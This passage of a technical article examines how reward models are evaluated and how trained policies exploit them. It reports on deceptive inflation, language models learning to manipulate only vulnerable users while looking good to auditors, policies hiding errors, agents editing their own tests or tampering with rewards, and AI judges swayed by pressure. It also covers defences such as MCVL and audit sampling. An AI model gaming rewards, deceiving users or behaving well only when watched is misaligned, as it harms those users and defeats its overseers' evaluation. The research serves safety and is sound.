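Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if what the judge sees depends only on what happened, and the resulting policy falls short of the best one, it must show at least one of the two. The core of the argument is short. For any policy π, let *E*⁺(π) be the average amount by which the judge overestimates its trajectories, and *E*⁻(π) the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. The return that the judge perceives is

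$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

Let π_obs be the policy with the highest perceived return and π* the policy with the highest true return. If π_obs has a lower true return than π*, it can match or exceed the perceived return of π* only if

$$E^{+}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - E^{-}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) > E^{+}(\pi^*) - E^{-}(\pi^*)$$

So compared with the best policy, either overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation is lower, which is overjustification. More comparisons would not help, because the result already assumes that the reward model has learned the judge's preferences perfectly.

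In the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, evaluators approved more programs although correctness barely improved, which is a practical case of inflation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a related risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

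The study measured the policies' behaviour, not the ranking accuracy of a reward model, but when only 2% of users are vulnerable, a good average would prove little. If a reward model ordered every pair of responses correctly for ordinary users and every pair wrongly for vulnerable ones, its accuracy would be 98% and its average tau 0.96, even though it would reward manipulation whenever manipulation works. Separate results for different groups of users would reveal the problem, but only if the evaluator knew which groups to separate.

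AI judges may be even easier to sway. Wu asked language models released mainly in 2024 and 2025 to choose between two responses, then told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. The experiment shows that a judge's ranking can depend on what it is told after reading both responses. Wu applied the pressure in a follow-up message, so whether a policy could achieve the same effect from within its response remains untested.

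### Behaviour that the stored data miss

Fixed test data cannot show how a reward model treats behaviour that the policy discovers later. Return to the software assistant, and suppose the stored data contain 50 successes, 49 visible failures and 1 hidden failure. The reward model scores them 8.8, 0 and 8.8. It orders all 2,450 pairs of a success and a visible failure correctly, ties the hidden failure with the 50 successes, and wrongly ranks it above the 49 visible failures. An evaluator who knew the true outcomes would calculate

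$$\tau_b = \frac{2450 - 49}{\sqrt{2549 \times 2499}} \approx 0.95$$

After training, the policy hides most of its errors. A new sample contains 50 successes, 10 visible failures and 40 hidden ones. The same reward model now orders 500 pairs correctly and 400 wrongly and ties 2,000 pairs that differ in truth, so

$$\tau_b = \frac{500 - 400}{\sqrt{2900 \times 900}} \approx 0.06$$

The reward model is the same in both tests, but training changed how often the policy produced the behaviour that the reward model scores incorrectly. An evaluator who took the reference ranking from the original judge would find a tau of 1 both times, because the judge and the reward model make the same mistake.

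The stored data may not contain the behaviour. If the old policy hides an error once in 10,000 runs, a random test set of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of including no such case. The optimiser may try many more runs than the test set contains.

Such a check can miss reward tampering entirely, for example when a coding agent edits its own tests. Tau on the stored trajectories could be exactly 1 even though the reward the policy receives is no longer related to the task.

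### Tampering with a reward found by search

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a reward chosen for its good results would withstand a form of tampering that was absent when it was chosen. The tasks were small grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes. The agent received a reward for solving the task and an internal reward for satisfying four artificial needs by seeing new views, picking objects up, dropping them, and opening or closing things.

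An automated search trained agents on 240 versions of the internal reward, each with different settings for the four needs. The best version from one of the two search methods helped agents learn both training tasks and a third task that the search had not used. Metoyer then retrained agents with this reward on one of the training tasks and gave them an extra action that instantly set all four needs to zero.

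The reward counts a drop in the needs as satisfaction, so the reset pays out everything at once. Each need starts at 0.5, and its contribution is its weight times the square of its level. A reset at the first step therefore pays

$$(0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.64$$

which is also the most internal reward that an agent can earn in an episode. The table shows the results of 20 training runs with the reset action and 20 without it.

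| | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate during training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that learned the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Internal reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The internal reward rose slightly while success fell sharply. Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286, so when the reset was available, agents did better without the internal reward.

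Near the end of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their overall behaviour was still close to random, probably because the reset removed the guidance the internal reward had provided. Once an agent has emptied its needs, picking up a key or opening a door earns little or nothing extra.

Metoyer did not measure ranking agreement, but the design shows why a ranking of finished episodes might miss this failure. An agent that resets its needs and then solves the task earns more than one that only resets them, so the combined reward can still rank those two episodes correctly. The agents lost the reward for intermediate steps, which had helped them find the solution.

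The search had trained agents on every candidate reward, which is a more demanding test than computing tau on stored data. This did not prevent the collapse, because the search could not penalise a weakness that no agent had been able to exploit. Metoyer recommends adding any exploits that designers can anticipate to the environments used for choosing a reward. The evidence for the collapse comes from one reward on one task, and that reward was produced without human comparisons.

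### Learning that resists tampering

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces MCVL, a method meant to stop a policy from learning to tamper when an opportunity appears during training. MCVL first learns a reward model from experience without tampering. When the agent later receives a reward that differs sharply from the model's prediction, MCVL simulates two short training runs, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both resulting policies with the current reward model and an estimate of later returns, and accepts the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

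In one test environment, an agent should push a box upwards, but a button at the bottom gives 5 points and leads the agent to push the box down. After training on the button's reward, the simulated policy pushes the box down more often. The current reward model still rewards upward movement, so it scores that policy lower and MCVL discards the experience. In a variant where the agent can collect the 5 points without neglecting the box, MCVL accepts the points.

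The researchers tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots with faulty sensors or hidden bonuses. Policies from ordinary training earned a high observed return, but their true performance suffered. In all seven tasks, policies trained with MCVL performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

Simpler defences did less well. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward also removed useful information, and the policy never reached its best performance. Freezing the reward model after the initial training matched the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so a reward model learned before any tampering is often good enough. But in one grid world the frozen model led to reward hacking, and true performance fell sharply. In one run with a four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above what was achievable while true performance collapsed.

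Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated returns of both simulated policies are within ε of their true returns, accepting an experience cannot lower the true return by more than 2ε compared with leaving it out. This condition is hard to meet because the new policies may visit states absent from the initial data. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so small losses could accumulate over a long training run.

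MCVL's initial data must be free of tampering. Without any initial training, MCVL did no better than ordinary learning. In the box-pushing task, 300 steps of initial training in a version without the button were enough for every run to avoid the exploit. For the robots, random behaviour supplied suitable data because it almost never triggered the faults. If the initial reward favours the wrong behaviour, MCVL will accept experience that reinforces it.

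MCVL also needs information that the policy cannot corrupt. In one grid world, an agent should water tomatoes but can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. MCVL resisted this only when the researchers gave it a separate model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really watered.

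## Judging a reward model without the true reward

An experimenter with a simulator can compute Kendall's tau against the true reward because the program supplies that reward, but the developer of a chatbot or a household robot has no such program. If the developer could get the true reward of any behaviour for free, they would train the policy on it directly and not need a reward model. Developers use reward models because trustworthy judgements are expensive, and that expense limits testing as much as training.

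Developers usually train the reward model on some of the human comparisons and measure its accuracy on the rest. This tests whether the model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its training data. But the same people labelled both sets, using the same screens and instructions, so the test labels repeat any systematic error in the training labels.

Suppose a reward model agrees with 90% of the held-out labels, and 90% of those labels are true. If the model disagrees with the labels exactly where they are false, it orders every pair correctly. If it disagrees only where they are true, it orders 80% correctly. Its tau against the true reward could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If only 70% of the labels are true, the same 90% agreement could mean a tau anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

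### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Evaluators cannot infer what people want from behaviour alone, even if they can predict every action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

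Someone who keeps eating cake may like cake and act sensibly, want to avoid cake and choose badly every time, or want nothing and eat from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Every reward function *R* fits this behaviour, because there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces the observed policy π.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. In one absurd explanation, the person wants nothing and follows π. In another, the person gets 1 point for doing whatever π does and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A program for either needs only a few more lines than a program for π. No explanation can be much shorter, because each must contain enough information to reproduce π.

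A realistic explanation is probably longer. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. The paper argues for this step without proving it, but it does prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite, provided that the programming language can express a change of sign briefly. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

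The same symmetry affects comparisons, which is why TTP, which learns how far to trust each expert, fails when hostile experts outnumber reliable ones. If most judges tended to pick the worse option, a reward model with a tau of 1 against their choices would have a tau of -1 against what they wanted. Hardly anyone believes that annotators in general do this, but that judgment rests on background knowledge about people and cannot come from the choices themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative assumption, and suggest that people often agree about each other's wishes because they share such assumptions.

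### Corrupted rewards and richer data

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a related result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every state has a true reward, and a corruption function determines the reward the learner observes there. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

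The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one world, the true reward per step is 0 for showering and 1 for baking. In the mirror world, these values are swapped, but the corruption also differs, so the robot observes the same rewards. Over 100 steps, a robot that always showers loses 100 points in the first world and none in the second, and a robot that always bakes does the reverse. One that splits its time equally loses 50 in both. No strategy can guarantee a loss below 50, half the worst possible loss, because the robot's experience is identical in the two worlds. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to rewards inferred from behaviour.

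Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem. The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it cannot check the false reading against any other observation. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show that even a learner that knows corruption is rare and tries to allow for it can do almost as badly as possible.

Their remedy is "decoupled" data, which let the learner learn about one state while it is in another. If at most two locations have faulty sensors and the robot can learn about the shower from five locations, at least three of the five reports are correct, so the majority gives the true reward. In general, if at most *q* locations are corrupt, reports from more than 2*q* locations are enough. A single report is enough if it comes from a location known to be safe, such as a laboratory where people evaluate the robot's behaviour carefully.

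The majority argument holds only if the error depends on where the learner is, not on what it is asking about. If a log hides an error message, five judges who read that log will all overrate the software installation. An extra check on a reward model is therefore useful only if it uses a different source of evidence, such as running the installed program.

Without richer data, a developer can at least optimise less aggressively. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* analyses a learner that picks at random from the states with the highest observed rewards instead of taking the top one. In the earlier example with 100 outcomes, the learned reward ranked the worst outcome first. Choosing that outcome earns 1 point of true reward, while choosing at random among the top ten earns 86.5 on average. This works only when good outcomes greatly outnumber corrupt ones near the top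 of the learned ranking.

Richer data also have to be interpreted correctly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, showed language models the history of a simple game. The reported payouts could have come from an honest scorekeeper or from one who had begun to report the opposite of every result. One verified result, printed beside the scorekeeper's report for that round, was enough to tell which. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters caught the lying scorekeeper every time. But when the scorekeeper was honest and nothing in the game had changed, it still called the scorekeeper a liar in 38% of cases. An AI evaluator with this bias would reject honest feedback as manipulated. The models tested are older and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so current models may do much better.

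### A person's ranking of trajectories

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses human judgement in place of the true reward. It is the tau-b between a person's ranking of trajectories and a reward function's ranking of them. Muslimani and colleagues tested whether it helps people choose reward functions, recruiting 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The task was a grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences.

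When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They succeeded 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient for each function, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. The 41% improvement the paper reports is relative; the absolute gain was about 28 percentage points. Participants also found the task less demanding. They seemed to finish sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excluded the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

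The researchers ranked the trajectories by the task's own measure of success, the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, rather than having a human expert rank them. The coefficient participants received was therefore computed from what was in effect the true reward. The study's headline figure shows that people choose better when they have a good score, but not that a person's ranking would have produced a good score.

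The choices were also easy for any reasonable measure to get right. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, policies trained on the worse function earned an average return below 2, while those trained on the better one earned between about 30 and 52. Choosing between two fairly good reward models is harder.

A false ranking would directly distort the coefficient, as Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge. With 12 trajectories, moving the worst one to the top reverses 11 of the 66 pairs. The correct reward function would then score 0.67, and a function that shared the expert's error would score 1. The same would happen if an honest expert overrated a trajectory because the video did not show the damage. Whoever selects the trajectories could also raise a reward function's score by leaving out the bad behaviour it favours.

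### Crowd votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measures on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, predicted the quality of policies trained with a reward model. The benchmark contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous language models. The responses came from 20 models.

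The researchers tested nine reward models with the same starting policy, Llama 3.1 Instruct with 8 billion parameters. The starting policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them by score. The researchers labeled the highest-scored response as preferred and drew the rejected response at random from the ranking. They then trained one policy on each reward model's labels with DPO and put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where 12,190 votes determined their ratings.

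| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Tau over 20 chat models | Rating of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
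| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |

Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of the ratings, while the Kendall and Spearman correlations were almost unrelated to them. Across the nine rows, the Pearson correlation with the rating was 0.71 for accuracy and 0.06 for Kendall's tau.

Tau and pairwise accuracy carry the same information when they describe the same pairs, but here they describe different ones. Accuracy was measured on pairs of responses. For tau, the researchers used each reward model's choices to rank the 20 chat models that had written the responses, then compared that ranking with the crowd's ranking of the same models. The result is therefore not evidence against using tau to compare responses.

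Ranking chat models is easier than ranking individual responses because errors average out. Suppose people prefer model X's response to model Y's 60% of the time, and a reward model reverses 40% of their judgements at random. It will prefer X's response 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so with enough comparisons it still ranks X first. Skywork-Gemma-27B, for example, had the lowest accuracy of the nine but ranked the chat models best. Training, however, uses every label, including the false ones. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same project, accordingly suggests accuracy for ranking responses and Spearman correlation for ranking models.

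With only nine reward models, the correlations are imprecise. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the interval around 0.06 runs from about -0.6 to 0.7. The policies were also rated close together. The best was 44 rating points above the worst, which means it would win about 56% of their comparisons. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the untrained model's 1178, but the differences were within the margin of error.

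Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This fits the earlier experiments, but when many measures are compared on nine data points, some correlations would be high by chance.

Crowd votes have biases that a policy can exploit. The benchmark includes a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that in effect prefers longer responses. It agreed with 59.8% of the votes, more than several trained reward models did, including two multibillion-parameter models from the nine in the table above and one with 340 billion parameters. It agreed with only 6.1% of the votes won by the shorter response. Nemotron-340B was the most accurate reward model on those votes, yet its policy received the lowest rating.

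Voters also cannot easily check technical answers. Frick and colleagues built a second test from questions with verifiable answers, such as programming problems with automatic tests. InternLM2-7B chose the correct program over an incorrect one in only 44% of pairs, worse than guessing, but the policy trained with it came third in the crowd's ratings. The same website supplied the votes for grading both the reward models and the policies, so any taste or blind spot that voters share would make accuracy seem to predict policy performance better than it does. An organised group of voters could also distort both sets of grades.

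### Automatically ranked policies

Ranking two dozen policies by hand would take a lot of work. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) instead construct a series of policies whose order they expect to know in advance. Their measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), requires only pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories. They assume that all the preferred trajectories come from an expert who acts optimally under the true reward.

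The method first estimates, from the preferred trajectories, how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. Call this estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*). It then trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories and improves that policy step by step, using the rule

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

A smaller α gives larger steps. If a policy is equally likely to take either of two actions whose values differ by 2, and α is 1, the new policy takes the better action 88% of the time. Repeating the rule produces a series of policies that runs from the rejected behaviour to the expert's. The evaluator runs each policy, scores it with the candidate reward model and computes the Spearman correlation between those scores and the expected order. PPAC is the average of this correlation over starting states.

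Wang and colleagues tested it on five rewards for each of two tasks: finding a key and a door in a grid world, and making a simulated cheetah run.

| Reward | Coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
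| Constant or random | -1.00 | -0.94 | -0.93 |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gave four of the five rewards a perfect score, while PPAC distinguished between them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of pairwise comparison, but a full ranking is also a set of pairwise comparisons. The coefficient used only pairs of an expert trajectory and a mediocre one, which even a distorted reward orders correctly. PPAC used 5 or 20 policies of graded quality. Kendall's tau over those same policies would probably have distinguished between the rewards too.

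The researchers also judged the quality of the five rewards by how they had built them. They did not test whether a higher PPAC predicts a better policy after training, which is what a developer would want to know.

A step of the rule can make the policy worse, although the paper states that each step improves it from every state. Suppose a robot can take a bridge or a longer road. The road is worth 5. The bridge is worth 10 if the robot crosses carefully and -10 if it doesn't. The rejected policy takes the bridge half the time but is careful on only 1% of those crossings, so its average return is -2.4. An expert would cross carefully, so *Q* rates the bridge above the road. With α = 10, one step raises the share of trips by bridge to 62% but the chance of a careful crossing to only 7%. The average return falls to -3.5, yet the method ranks the new policy higher. The near-perfect scores of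 the true rewards suggest that such reversals were rare in the two tasks. They may be more common where the expert's route is dangerous for a beginner.

PPAC depends heavily on correct labels. If someone swaps the preferred and rejected trajectories, the method treats the worse behaviour as the expert's and builds the series in the wrong direction, so the true reward could score close to -1. If the preferred trajectories come from a policy that hides its errors, later policies in the series will hide more of them, and a reward model that favours hiding errors will score well. Wang and colleagues note that a high score validates a reward model only for behaviour that the supplied trajectories cover. The series ends at the expert, so it would not include anything like the spinning Reacher arm.

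### Agreement among top-scored responses

Errors among the highest-scored responses do the most damage, so an evaluator might ignore the rest of the ranking. A simple way to do this is to count how many of the 100 best responses under one reward are also among the 100 best under another. But this requires a second reward, so it cannot replace a missing true reward.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) face this limit when checking a method that reconstructs what a language model learned from RLHF. They collect responses to the same prompts from the model before and after training, then train a new reward function to pick out the trained model's response from several by the original. In theory, the reconstructed score reflects how much more likely training made a response. If training made one response ten times more likely and left another's probability unchanged, the first would score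 ln 10, or about 2.3 points, higher.

The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the reference rewards in every setting, which the researchers could calculate only because they had the reference rewards. A correlation of 0.89 still allows large differences in which items score highest. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, only about two thirds of the top 10% under one reward are in the top 10% under the other. For the top 1%, the overlap is about half.

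A faithful reconstruction can still be a bad reward. If RLHF taught a model to pad its answers, the reconstruction should reward padding. Beigi and colleagues look for such faults by splitting the score into contributions from many learned features. They flag the features whose contributions are unusually large on known examples of reward hacking, and report that these features identify hacked responses with more than 90% precision. The method needs examples of a fault to find it, so it could miss a new exploit. It could also miss an exploit that a policy uses on very few prompts.

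### Why researchers still use tau

Tau against a known reward is still useful in research, even with these substitutes available. Policy performance, the main alternative, depends on the quality of both the reward and the optimiser. To grade the reward functions in their user study, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, and the results for a single reward function still varied widely. One of the better functions had an average final return of 39 with a standard deviation of 39. A researcher who had trained only one agent on it could easily have judged it excellent or useless. Computing the coefficient required no training beyond that needed to produce the trajectories.

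Tau also detects differences between rewards that lead to the same optimal policy. Such rewards may rank mediocre behaviour differently, which matters when a robot has to learn while already in use. Users can trace a low tau to particular pairs of trajectories. One participant in the user study valued the chart because it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not".

A 2026 paper on specifying rewards without sampling from the environment also prefers Kendall's tau to policy performance. This is reasonable when the research question is about the reward itself. But if a paper claims that its reward will train better policies, testing that claim requires training policies on the reward. Reporting both measures then helps readers see whether a failure came from the reward or from policy training.

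### Trusted audit samples

A developer who cannot obtain the true reward for every behaviour may still be able to obtain it, or a close approximation, for a few hundred. Auditors could run the code, check the sources or inspect the robot's finished work, with more time and information than the original annotators had. They should work independently of those annotators, and their judgements should stay out of the training data. These judgements are a small-scale version of the richer data in the corrupted-reward theorem.

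If the auditors judge *m* pairs drawn independently at random, and the reward model orders a share *a* of them correctly, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\text{SE}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

Without ties, tau is 2*a* − 1, so its standard error is twice that of *a*. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a reward model with an accuracy of 80% and a tau of 0.6.

| Audited pairs | Margin on accuracy | Margin on tau |
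|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | ±0.22 |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±0.16 |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±0.08 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±0.05 |

Ranking a few trajectories produces many pairs, but because these pairs share trajectories, they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, but tau between two unrelated rankings of them has a standard deviation of 0.22, about what 20 independent pairs would give.

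Such small samples can still sort reward functions that differ widely. In their grid world, Muslimani and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well small samples agreed with a large one. Samples of 12 trajectories averaged 0.83, which means that on average they put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order as the large sample did. The standard deviation between samples was 0.11, so some did noticeably worse. With 100 trajectories, it was only 0.01.

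Two reward models are easier to compare than to grade separately if both score the same audited pairs. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 400 pairs, and the first is right on 38 of those and the second on 22. The first is ahead by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. Two separate samples of 400 pairs would give a standard error of about 2.8 at this level of accuracy, so the same lead could easily be due to chance.

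An audit can also estimate how many labels are false. If auditors re-judge a random sample of the training comparisons and find that 10% are mislabeled, the developer can bound the reward model's true accuracy, as in the example with held-out labels. If the false labels cluster on one topic or one annotator, that suggests manipulation.

Random audits often miss rare faults. If 300 randomly chosen responses contain no hidden failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 responses with no failures. Auditing the behaviour that the optimiser selects is far more efficient. In the example with 100 outcomes, checking only the highest-scored outcome reveals the fault. Auditors can sample the winners of best-of-*n* selection, or the responses whose scores have risen most since training began. Tau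 on such a sample describes only those responses, so it should be reported separately from tau on a random sample.

Audits have to continue during training because the outputs that the reward model judges change as the policy changes. Audits also become less reliable when a developer uses them repeatedly to choose among models. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good reward models on 100 pairs each, with a standard error of 4 points and independent errors. The highest-scoring model will, on average, appear about 7.5 points more accurate than it is. Testing the chosen model on a fresh set of pairs removes this bias.

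Even a careful audit can miss manipulation aimed at people other than the auditors. In experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, language models learned to manipulate only the simulated users who were vulnerable to it. Auditors who talked to such a model would probably see its good behaviour, so they would need to examine its conversations with the users it was trained on.
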